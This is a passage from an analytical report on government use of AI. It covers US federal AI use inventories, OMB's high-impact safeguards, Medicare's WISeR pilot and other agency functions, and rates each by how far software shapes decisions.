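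Prosecutors are also investigating the state agency that built Diella over suspected corruption in its tenders, although these do not include Diella's development, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. The case points to a weakness in the original promise, because whoever controls the software, its data and the criteria for a tender can still influence who wins.

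Rama's government also promised 83 AI assistants, one for each of the governing party's members of parliament, by the end of 2026. The assistants would transcribe sessions and brief members on what they had missed, which is Level 1. Albania currently counts as Level 1 for forecasting, although it has announced a Level 4 use. A forecaster who recorded the minister's appointment as the first routine use would be wrong by at least a year.

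### Do centralised states move faster?

Centralised governments seem to start faster. The UAE launched its first agents about a month after announcing its target, and a cabinet that answers to one ruler can order every ministry to take part. The intelligence agencies' early move to the cloud fits this pattern, since only a few parties had to agree to it.

The evidence for faster delivery is much weaker. England put a Level 4 system into full use in five months and Australia in 16, and both are democracies with independent courts. Like the UAE, both had central control of a particular service, as many democracies do for taxes, pensions and exams. The UAE is also small. It plans to train 80,000 federal employees, while the US federal civilian workforce is about two million. Any small country with good digital records could therefore achieve some of the UAE's speed.

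Political systems probably differ more in what happens after launch. Ombudsmen, courts, journalists and opposition parties forced the four withdrawals described above. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the Cardiff study covered only western democracies, so it doesn't show how often other governments cancel systems. A government with fewer independent critics will probably keep a faulty system longer, and outsiders may never hear of the faults. Its adoption curve will look smoother than a democracy's even if its software makes as many mistakes.

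A fair guess is that small, centralised states are one or two years ahead of the US federal government at Levels 1 and 2. No centralised state has yet published evidence of a comparable lead at Level 4. Mira's launch in March 2027 will be an early test. If Mira only fills in forms for an official to approve, it will be a Level 1 tool, but if it can renew a licence or refuse a permit without an official, the UAE will have started to deliver what it announced.

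## How many federal AI uses shape decisions now

OMB combines the agencies' yearly AI use case inventories into one file, and the latest, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses. Probably about 240 of these, across the agencies that report, were both in operation and important to a decision. The 240 figure is the better starting point for a forecast, but it is an estimate because the file includes planned systems as well as working ones, and agencies disagree about which uses are important.

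### What the inventories count and leave out

OMB requires agencies to list planned AI uses as well as working ones, and a retired use stays on the list for one more year. The list covers both standalone AI and AI inside other software, whether agency staff or a contractor built it.

Federal AI inventories have some large omissions. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't report, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. Basic and applied research is mostly exempt. Brookings notes that the inventories also miss AI deployed through DOGE. Agencies can withhold other entries from the public when disclosure law allows. According to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, and 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The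 public could therefore see at most 61.

OMB lists twenty common AI uses, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and searching agency information, that an agency may report once however many offices rely on them. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The most widely used AI in government therefore barely affects the count. An examiner who pasted a case file into a chatbot and followed its advice would be working at Level 3. OMB requires a separate entry for any high-impact use, but the agency would first have to know about it.

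Other uses are missing because agencies did not report them. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, about two months late. That September, its inspector general found that the inventory omitted a $300,000 pilot, bought from the data company Palantir, to detect fraud in pandemic loans (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)). The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent, which is Level 2 work.

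The lists also contain entries that don't belong. Brookings found that some agencies had reported general statistical languages such as R as AI uses, sometimes more than once. In an audit of the 2022 inventories, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies, and two of the lists included software that turned out not to be AI.

### Why the growth rate is 105% or 69%

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase in reported uses over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings put it at 69%, because they used different totals for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December, the day after reports were due. By 23 January, OMB's updated *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies.

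The four late agencies were Justice with 240 uses, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the National Credit Union Administration with 16, which together account for the whole difference of 376. The 105% figure therefore treats every AI use at the Justice Department as new in 2025, so 69% is the better number. The choice of baseline matters even more for uses that agencies flagged as serious, which nearly doubled from December's count of 227 but rose 27% from January's 351.

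Even 69% overstates the growth. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, mainly by adding research projects, rather than how much AI it used. Without NASA, the government-wide increase is 51%. The Energy Department's total rose from 79 to 340, and its past totals have also changed with the definition of research. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that officials at both agencies said a clarified definition had reduced their 2024 counts. Excluding both agencies, the increase is 40%.

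The table's 2024 figures come from OMB's January page, and its 2025 figures come from *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register rebuilt from OMB's file in August 2026. "Flagged" means rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 and high-impact in 2025.

| Agency | Entries, 2024 | Entries, 2025 | Flagged, 2024 | Flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | 145 | 215 |
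| Justice | 240 | 314 | 124 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 238 | 34 | 55 |
| Energy | 79 | 340 | 3 | 29 |
| Social Security | 23 | 33 | 9 | 9 |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 | 4 | 2 |
| NASA | 18 | 425 | 0 | 1 |
| All others | 1,090 | 1,447 | 32 | 20 |
| Total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 351 | 445 |

Veterans Affairs accounts for 70 of the 94 additional flagged uses, and for nearly half of all high-impact uses in 2025. But its deployed uses rose only 6%, from 130 in 2024 to 138 in 2025, while its total inventory entries rose 60%, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). Most of the extra entries were planned or discontinued projects. MeriTalk, another trade news site, reported 136 uses in development or acquisition, 21 pilots and 72 retirements.

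### How many are in operation

Across the government, the 2025 file lists 1,479 uses that agencies had not yet deployed, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. It gives no stage for the remaining 338. Among entries with a known stage, 59% were at the pilot stage or earlier and 32% were deployed.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gave the number "deployed or piloted" as 1,818, but that figure includes all 338 entries with no stage listed, because it was calculated by subtracting only the pre-deployment and retired uses from the total of 3,611. The known pilots and deployed uses come to 1,480.

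Published summaries of OMB's file don't show how many high-impact uses are deployed, but agency figures allow an estimate. Veterans Affairs had 90 deployed high-impact uses in April 2026, after moving four others out of deployment, which implies 94 before then. Energy had deployed only two of its 29. For Justice, MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that 188 of the department's 315 entries, or 60%, were active. The department's own list has one more entry than OMB's. If the same share of its 114 high-impact uses were active, that would be about 68. The other agencies have 87 high-impact uses, and about 28 of those would be deployed at the government-wide rate of 32%.

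The total is about 190 deployed high-impact uses. It would fall to about 160 if Justice had deployed its high-impact uses at only the government-wide rate, and rise to about 240 if Justice had deployed 80% of them and the smaller group had deployed 60% of its own. The higher end is plausible because most of Justice's deployed uses are for law enforcement, where high-impact uses are common, and its unfinished projects are mainly administrative. About 127 entries have an answer on testing, one of the safeguard fields that only deployed high-impact uses must complete, so a total far below that is unlikely.

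Agencies labeled another 110 uses "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", meaning they rebutted OMB's presumption. If a third to 60% of these are deployed, they add 35 to 65 systems, many of which probably score or flag cases at Level 2. Adding the midpoint brings the estimate to about 240, a little under a quarter of all deployed entries.

The high-impact label also only loosely tracks which tools shape decisions. Veterans Affairs applied it to a voice assistant for its call centres, which may not shape any decisions. Health and Human Services has the longest inventory of any agency, including 89 uses in health and medicine, but labelled only two of its uses high-impact. Some of its unlabelled tools probably belong in the estimate.

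### How uses lost the label

The share of entries with a serious label fell from 16.5% to 12.3% as the definition narrowed. Brookings tried to isolate the effect of the new rules by matching more than 1,000 entries that had the same agency and name in both years. Of these uses, 207 had the label in 2024. A year later, 32 of them had lost it and eight others had gained it, a net loss of 24, or about 12% of the original 207.

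If the narrower rules had the same effect on every agency, the old rules would have flagged roughly 500 uses in 2025 instead of 445. NASA's research entries also lower the percentage. Without NASA, 500 flagged uses would be about 16% of the inventory, compared with 16.6% in 2024. Almost all of the apparent fall therefore comes from the new rules and NASA's reporting. AI uses that affect decisions seem to have grown about as fast as other AI uses.

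The matched sample covers only 59% of the uses flagged in 2024. If an agency renamed a tool, the match would have failed, and the agency could have changed the tool's label at the same time. Of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025, 262 had no match in the earlier list. They may be new systems or old ones under new names.

Agencies also apply the same test differently. When an output was not the principal basis for a decision, Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked the use as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact. Customs and Border Protection, part of the same department, kept the high-impact label while noting that the output wasn't the sole basis for action. Two Justice Department offices disagreed about whether what appears to be the same tool is high-impact. The tool predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has influenced eligibility for early release.

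Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that whether an output is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell". Friedler would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would include many Level 1 tools, but auditors could apply it far more consistently, and a count based on it would be more useful for forecasting.

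The government has since encouraged agencies to read the "high-impact" label more narrowly. OPM's hiring memo of 27 August 2026 excludes most AI support for evaluating job applicants, including screening résumés, checking minimum qualifications and summarising candidates, provided officials review the record themselves. Scoring and ranking can also be excluded if officials can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, and review the whole file before they certify the result. OPM considers the use high-impact if the AI is the only scorer and officials cannot review how it reached a score. OPM also asks for particular care with recommendations to reject someone.

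OPM wrote the memo because it thought agencies were being too careful. In its blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM gives the average time to hire as 87 days and blames part of the slow uptake of AI on an "overly cautious" reading of the high-impact standard. This is evidence that the label discourages agencies from adopting systems in the first place. It also means that hiring tools may spread in 2027 while the number of hiring uses labeled high-impact falls.

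### Missing safeguards

When an AI use is labeled high-impact, the agency must test the system before use, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. The agency must also provide a fail-safe and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal. OMB's 2025 reporting rules required details only for fully deployed uses.

In OMB's file, agencies reported completed testing for 45 high-impact uses and an established appeal process for 16. For another 34, they said an appeal process did not apply, in some cases because the law precluded one. For each safeguard, about 71% of the 445 entries have no answer. Not all of these blanks are failures to comply, since uses still in development were exempt from answering. Still, the 45 tested uses equal only about a quarter of the estimated 190 deployed uses, and the 16 with an appeal process equal 8%.

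Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information. It counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as still in progress. An agency may have tested a system without reporting it, so a blank field doesn't prove that the work wasn't done. Still, someone denied a benefit or stopped at a border can't use an appeal process that the agency hasn't disclosed.

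### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. They had known about similar requirements since March 2024. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies to find out what they had done.

Veterans Affairs had the most work to do and reported the fullest compliance. It filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and avoided the requirement for four others by retiring them or returning them to pre-deployment. OMB's combined file probably predates those answers, because it shows completed testing for only 45 uses across the government. If the department's answers were complete, the share of deployed high-impact uses with missing information has fallen from over 85% to roughly half.

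Results at other agencies were uneven. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short of the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses and gave no information on appeals for the other two. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records system, but its one deployed high-impact use still did not meet every requirement.

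The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from the only two deployed uses that had it, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Removing it may well have been right for a general office tool, and the earlier label shows that Level 1 uses can be counted as high-impact. But the change also ended the agency's duty to comply with the requirements for high-impact uses.

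The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had published no update by the time of FedScoop's report. Justice and Homeland Security accounted for 169 high-impact uses, or 38% of the total. Homeland Security had been partially shut down for more than 50 days, although the agencies had known the deadline for a year.

Agencies could also have asked for a waiver. A Chief AI Officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, and the agency must tell OMB and publish a summary. FedScoop found very few waivers. Its one example was a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for which the Department of Energy had waived the independent review. The department did not classify that tool as high-impact, so it did not need a waiver.

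Agencies can change a system's label or stage more easily than they can obtain a waiver, which requires a written risk assessment of that system. This probably explains the shortage of waivers better than widespread compliance does. People outside government can identify few systems that the deadline shut down, so these safeguards are unlikely to remove many deployed tools. They may have a larger effect by discouraging agencies from moving pilots into full use.

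Homeland Security updated its inventory in late July, nearly four months late. The department filled in most of the missing safeguard information but also downgraded several uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). For one travel-identity tool, it deleted safeguard information it had previously published and gave no reason. It moved a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to the pilot stage, where the safeguards may not apply, and deleted its safeguard information too. By then the department had also retired four uses, including an ICE tool for screening résumés that the agency had labelled high-impact and first deployed only in January.

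The update also showed that an inventory can lag behind actual use. ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews had been operational since June 2025, but the inventory published in January 2026 still listed it as pre-deployment. Anyone using that inventory to date the tool's first routine use would have put it at least seven months too late.

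## Which government functions have gone furthest

Each function below is rated by the highest level at which a US agency routinely handles real cases, because totals of AI uses don't show how far software has moved into any one kind of decision. Most software that decides without a person follows fixed rules, and OMB does not count such software as AI. Software that learns from data mostly still scores, flags or searches.

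### Disability and other benefits

The clearest Level 4 system in the federal government is at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Since May 2020, its software has granted some claims for a monthly payment to survivors of veterans who died of a service-related illness or injury. The software reads scanned death certificates and applications, applies written rules, authorises the payment and produces the letter. If it can't grant a claim, it passes the file to staff, so it never refuses anyone.

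*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), by the VA's inspector general, estimated that the software made about 8,100 such grants in the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of them, but at least 2% led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million, for reasons such as a death unrelated to military service. Nearly all the decisions or letters also broke a legal or procedural requirement, usually by failing to list the evidence or the findings in the survivor's favour. An analyst had reported the missing evidence lists in April 2020, but staff closed the report that month, and the quality checklist for automated decisions didn't cover the problem. In July 2026 the inspector general closed two of the review's three recommendations but still lists the one about fixing the automation as open.

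The PACT Act, a 2022 law, required VA to plan its new technology around several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". In its plan, VA did not tell Congress that it had already automated some death claims from end to end.

Officials have been firmer about the role of people in the rest of the benefits system. Robert Orifici, VA's deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", U.S. Medicine reported. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, said the AI "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to Government Executive (2026). Both statements can be true, since a survivor's claim is not a disability claim and the death-benefit software uses fixed rules rather than AI. A listener could still conclude that a person decides every claim.

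For disability claims, VA uses a tool called Automated Decision Support, which gathers evidence for the employee who sets the rating. VA introduced it in December 2021, starting with high blood pressure, and it now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a military news site. The inspector general found wrong decisions in 27% of 60 early high-blood-pressure claims that had gone through the system, Fox News reported. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 17% to 39%. VA now puts its accuracy across all claims at 94.02% and says the average claim takes 80.7 days, down from 141.5, according to MeriTalk. The accuracy figure is hard to compare with the inspector general's finding because it comes from VA's own checks and covers every type of claim.

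VA also has the best data on how often staff overrule software. Its rating system issues warnings and calculates ratings and start dates from fixed rules, and staff can override it if they give a reason. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that staff made 50,800 overrides between April and September 2024. VA completed three million compensation and pension claims in the next fiscal year, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, so staff probably made three or four overrides per hundred claims.

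The inspector general judged about 5,200 of those overrides unwarranted, so staff were right to overrule the system roughly 90% of the time. In another 4,700 cases, they were right but gave an inadequate reason. Nobody published how many warnings staff accepted, so the share they rejected is unknown. VA's quality teams lost responsibility for reviewing overrides in 2020.

Veterans can appeal a rating, usually by submitting new evidence, asking for a more senior reviewer or going to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. A survivor whose claim succeeds has little reason to appeal, but the missing findings could still matter because favourable findings bind VA in later decisions.

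The next step may come in VA's disability programme, which paid over $195 billion to 6.9 million veterans and their families in fiscal 2025. Thomas (2026), GAO's chief scientist, told Congress in *VA Disability Benefits* that VA expects generative AI to be capable of document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication". An AI-drafted decision that a busy employee signs would be hard to distinguish from Level 3. Brookings classifies 17 of the Social Security Administration's AI uses as supporting public services and benefit processing. That agency has used predictive scores to speed up strong disability claims since 2006.

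### Medicare and veterans' health care

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began to require such permission for more than a dozen kinds of procedure in six states, in a pilot called WISeR. Private companies, one in each state, review the requests with the help of AI. The pilot covers about 6.4 million people and is due to run until the end of 2031.

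A doctor sends the company a request with medical records. Medicare will generally pay if the company approves the request and will deny the claim if it does not. A doctor may instead treat the patient first, and the company then reviews the claim before payment. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes that CMS has promised that licensed clinicians will make every final decision not to approve.

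Accounts differ on how much the AI does. Think Global Health reported that Humata Health, the Oklahoma contractor, approves 88% of requests immediately and has a physician and a nurse review the other 12%. If software alone makes those immediate approvals, they are Level 4. An unnamed engineer at one of the contractors told the same publication that the AI differs little from older text-analysis software and that CMS employees make the final decisions. By that account, the AI plays little or no part in the decisions. GAO concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies for certain claims (quoted in Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*), which is hard to reconcile with the engineer's account.

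The only figures on how often people overrule a first refusal come from Texas. A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, claims that 62% of requests there were approved at first and 84% after human review. If those figures are right, reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%. Some of those refusals may have been requests with missing documents, which would make the software look worse than it was. CMS could settle the question, but it has not published comprehensive data, according to a letter from 31 House Democrats quoted in Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), the members asked for the share of refusals that doctors overturned by talking to a reviewer.

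Records that EFF obtained show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The records also show that a month before launch the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. One request that should have been answered in three days took 83.

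CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse coverage. It takes the payment back if a patient wins on appeal, but a poor quality score reduces a company's payment by only 5% to 10%.

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials say prior approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous". A study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA* compared the six states with others over the first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in untargeted ones. CMS chose procedures that it considers overused, so some of the fall is probably avoided waste, but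 the figures don't show how much came from patients who needed the treatment and gave up.

The rules let doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like, ask to speak to another clinician and use the ordinary Medicare appeals process. But CMS found in February that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, and it complained of blank or incomplete letters in Washington State. Without a letter, a patient may not know what to appeal. Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, told the Senate that procedures in the state that once took about two weeks now take up to four times as long.

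Experience with private Medicare plans suggests that appeals catch few errors. A 2018 inspector general's report found that patients and doctors appealed only about 1% of refusals, though 75% of the refusals they appealed were overturned.

AI use is more established in VA's own hospitals. Since 2017 the REACH VET programme has used a statistical model of patients' records to identify the 0.1% at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. Clinicians then review each of these patients' care and decide what to offer. A 2021 evaluation found somewhat fewer recorded suicide attempts among flagged patients but no detectable change in deaths. The model is at Level 2, and patients can decline anything a clinician suggests after the review.

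### Policing and investigation

Brookings counts 170 law-enforcement uses among the Justice Department's reported AI uses and 86 among Homeland Security's. Most public information about these uses concerns leads, meaning names or places for an investigator to look at next. One example is the FBI's threat triage, which is among nine Justice Department law-enforcement uses that lost their risk label between the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

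Face recognition has the longest record. The FBI's system, fully operational since 2015, compares a photograph with a database of mugshots and returns a list of up to 50 possible matches. If each person appears only once, at least 49 of the faces on a full list belong to someone else. The FBI tells police to treat the list as a lead, not an identification. Congressional auditors reported in 2016 that when the right person was in the database, a list of 50 included them about 86% of the time. The FBI had not measured how often shorter lists included the right person or how often the system pointed to the wrong one.

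Police can still arrest someone because of a face-recognition match that was meant only as a lead, and nobody publishes how often officers reject a match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he did not commit after software matched his old driving-licence photograph to a shop video. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face search alone.

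Officers, prosecutors and judges make the final decisions. A defendant can challenge the evidence in court, but only if they know about the search, which police don't always disclose. People whom police investigate but never charge have almost no way to find out. This is Level 2, with occasional slips into Level 3.

### Immigration and visas

Since about 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a scoring tool with fixed rules to recommend whether to detain or release people it arrests. An officer makes the decision. In 2017 ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release. Reuters revealed the change the following year, and ICE attributed it to the president's enforcement orders. The New York Civil Liberties Union later calculated that ICE's New York office had released about 47% of people rated low-risk before the change and 3% afterwards. Officers could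 have overruled the tool but rarely did, although they were also under pressure from the same orders to detain more people. ICE also has a machine-learning model that scores, from 1 to 5, how likely someone under monitoring is to abscond.

ICE may have gone further with Mobile Fortify, a face-scanning app that officers began using in 2025 to check the identity and immigration status of people they stop. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of status, which an officer could prefer to a birth certificate. The Department of Homeland Security replied that the app is lawful and uses a deliberately high matching threshold. If Thompson's account is right, the app is at Level 3. There is no published error rate, but in one Oregon case an ICE officer testified that two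 scans of the same woman had returned two different names.

The role of AI in revoking student visas is also disputed. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to search social media for foreign students who appeared to support Hamas. In a trial that summer, government witnesses testified that Homeland Security analysts wrote reports on individual protesters, many of whose names came from a private website. Both accounts could be true, but AI had a small role in the process the witnesses described.

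A simple database match did more damage that spring. Officials checked the names of about 1.3 million foreign students against an FBI crime database, got about 6,400 matches and terminated the study records of thousands of students. Some had only dismissed charges or traffic offences. More than a hundred lawsuits followed, and ICE began restoring the records within weeks.

The right to appeal depends on the decision. Courts almost never review a consular officer's visa refusal, so the applicant's main remedy is to apply again. People in immigration detention could traditionally ask an immigration judge for release on bond, but in 2025 the government moved to deny bond hearings to those who had entered without inspection.

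### Tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reached Level 2 long before such systems were called AI. Since about 1970, it has used a formula derived from past audits to score individual returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. Staff review high-scoring returns and choose which to pursue. In September 2023, the IRS announced that AI had also helped it select 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit.

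The IRS can complete some audits by mail without an examiner. Its manual describes a program that opens the case, sends the notices and closes the case if the taxpayer doesn't reply. An examiner gets involved only when a letter comes in. This is Level 4 for a decision against the person, under fixed rules, and the IRS has worked this way since the 2000s. Many of these audits concern the earned income tax credit, which goes to low-paid workers.

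Researchers led by Hadi Elzayn estimated in 2023 that the IRS, which doesn't record race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Most of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit. IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told senators that the agency's initial findings supported the researchers' conclusion. The disparity went unnoticed for years because individual taxpayers couldn't see it.

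Taxpayers who disagree can go to the IRS's appeals office, or petition the Tax Court within 90 days of a formal notice. Those who don't reply lose most of this protection, whether they agree with the IRS or never read the letter. The IRS doesn't publish how often its staff set aside a high score.

### Writing and repealing regulations

In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE, the cost-cutting office, had built an AI tool to find federal rules that the law did not require. The goal was to eliminate half of about 200,000 rules by January 2026. According to documents the Post obtained, the housing department, HUD, had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. HUD employees said the tool had misread some of the law. A White House spokesman said no single plan had been approved, and HUD said the aim was not to replace its experts' judgment.

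In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and had already used it to draft an unpublished aviation rule. According to the report, the department's general counsel told staff that the rules only need to be good enough.

Formally, an agency's leaders make the decision and sign the rule. Anyone can comment on most proposals, and people whom a final rule harms can sue. A judge can strike the rule down if the agency hasn't given adequate reasons. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions that agencies took with AI's help, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports similar concerns that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend.

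Drafting is Level 1. Choosing rules for repeal is Level 2 if staff check each choice, and Level 3 if they simply accept the tool's list. The only hint that HUD's staff simply accepted the list is the pace of 1,083 sections in two weeks. Nobody has published how many of the tool's suggestions HUD's staff rejected.

A related use has gone further. FedScoop found that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, uses AI to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. This is a Level 2 use, and it affects grants, which an organisation can lose immediately.

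### Military targeting and planning

The Defense Department doesn't publish an AI inventory, so public information comes from interviews with officials and press reports. Its main system, Maven, began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. In February 2024, a technology officer at US Central Command told Bloomberg that the military had used Maven to help find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria, including a raid on more than 85 targets that month. The officer said people checked every suggestion.

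The same reporting gave accuracy figures, which are rarely available. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those results predate the language models the department has since added.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with Palantir, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic declined to say whether the military had used Claude in any particular operation. Claude may have summarised documents or done much more.

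Officially, a commander decides whether to strike. A 2023 directive requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If anyone records how often staff reject suggested targets, the figures are secret. The people targeted can't appeal, and at most their families may receive a discretionary payment.

### Where each function stands

| Function | Present level | Date reached | Strength of the evidence |
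|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 2 with AI; 4 for some grants under fixed rules | 2006; May 2020 | Strong; audited samples |
| Health care | 2 in VA hospitals; in Medicare, possibly 4 for approvals and 2 or 3 for refusals | 2017; January 2026 | Good on refusals and delays, poor on what the AI does |
| Policing | 2 | 2015 at the latest | Good on use, poor on errors |
| Immigration | 2; Level 3 disputed for face scans | About 2013; 2025 | Mixed; lawsuits and conflicting accounts |
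| Tax | 2; 4 for some unanswered audits under fixed rules | About 1970; 2000s | Good on older methods, poor on newer AI |
| Regulations | 1; Level 2 reported at HUD | 2025 | Weak; press reports that agencies qualify |
| Military | 2 | February 2024 at the latest | Weak; interviews and press reports |

### Why some functions are ahead

Software has taken over the most work in functions such as tax and benefits, where there are many similar cases and errors are hard to see. An agency saves a little staff time on each of a very large number of files, and the mistakes rarely provoke a complaint. Survivors who get money by mistake don't object, and a taxpayer who ignored a letter may never learn that the audit was wrong. Software has taken over less in criminal justice and rulemaking, where there are fewer cases and a judge may demand reasons, and in VA hospitals, where a clinician sees each patient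 whom the suicide-risk model flags.

Even in these functions, the share of cases can be tiny. The 8,100 automatic death-benefit grants equal about 0.3% of the claims VA completes in a year. Routine use at Level 4 began in 2020 for veterans' benefits, but there is no sign that it will soon reach half of all cases.

Medicare's pilot is an exception to the explanation above. Clinicians are supposed to check every refusal, and both the patient and the treating doctor notice a delay within days, so under that explanation AI should have come late to this work. Yet CMS went from announcement to launch in about six months, compared with a median of 16 months for the older decision systems.

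The difference is who could have stopped it. CMS launched the pilot under a law that lets it waive certain Medicare requirements for a test, and it didn't send the plan to Congress for review, although GAO later said it should have. Doctors at hospitals and clinics could see the errors but couldn't block a decision, while the clinicians who could block one worked for companies that earn more from refusals. Checking each case therefore seems to hold AI back only if the reviewer, like a judge but perhaps unlike a contractor's employee, is independent and can stop the decision before it takes effect.

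Visible errors still matter after launch because they create opposition. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have barred spending on WISeR. The bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The stopgap law that now funds the programme expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. The student records case ended much sooner because thousands of people lost their status in the same few weeks and could compare their experiences, as England's pupils did.

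The military is an exception in the other direction. It considers large numbers of possible targets, and outsiders can seldom see its mistakes, but no public evidence shows that it has moved beyond Level 2 in choosing whom to attack. Policy and the habits of command may be holding it there. It could also have gone further in secret, so a forecaster should treat Level 2 as the minimum.

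## Why AI is cheaper and quicker to install than cloud

Agencies adopting the cloud had to move records and programs off old machines, but staff can start using a language model by opening it in a browser and uploading a document. This difference explains most of the gap in time and cost. The gap narrows as AI gets closer to deciding cases, because the software then also needs a connection to the agency's records.

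### One department, two projects

The federal housing department, HUD, ran five of its most critical business systems on an ageing mainframe, with programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *UNISYS mainframe migration*, the systems support 30,000 users across more than 100 grant, subsidy and loan programmes. To move them to the cloud, HUD had to convert the programs to a newer language. The contractor TSRI says its share of the work was 1.3 million lines of code, which took eight months. The plan allowed two years for the whole project, and HUD's initial award was $20 million, or about $670 a user.

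If HUD had instead given the same people a chatbot, it would have had no code to convert and no records to move. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations, for $1 per agency.

| Step | Moving critical systems to the cloud | Giving staff a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 18 months of preparation, or a special award | $1 in the first year, then payment by use |
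| Data and code | About $4 million a system | None, while staff upload their own documents |
| Purchase | A contract written for the job | An order from a GSA price list |
| Security approval | Often over a year for a new service; usually $69,000 to $400,000 for the sponsoring agency | Reuse of an existing approval, plus the agency's own sign-off |
| Training | Mainly for technical staff | Introductory courses, some included in the price |
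| Total time | 2 to 3.5 years | About 5 months at the Defense Department |

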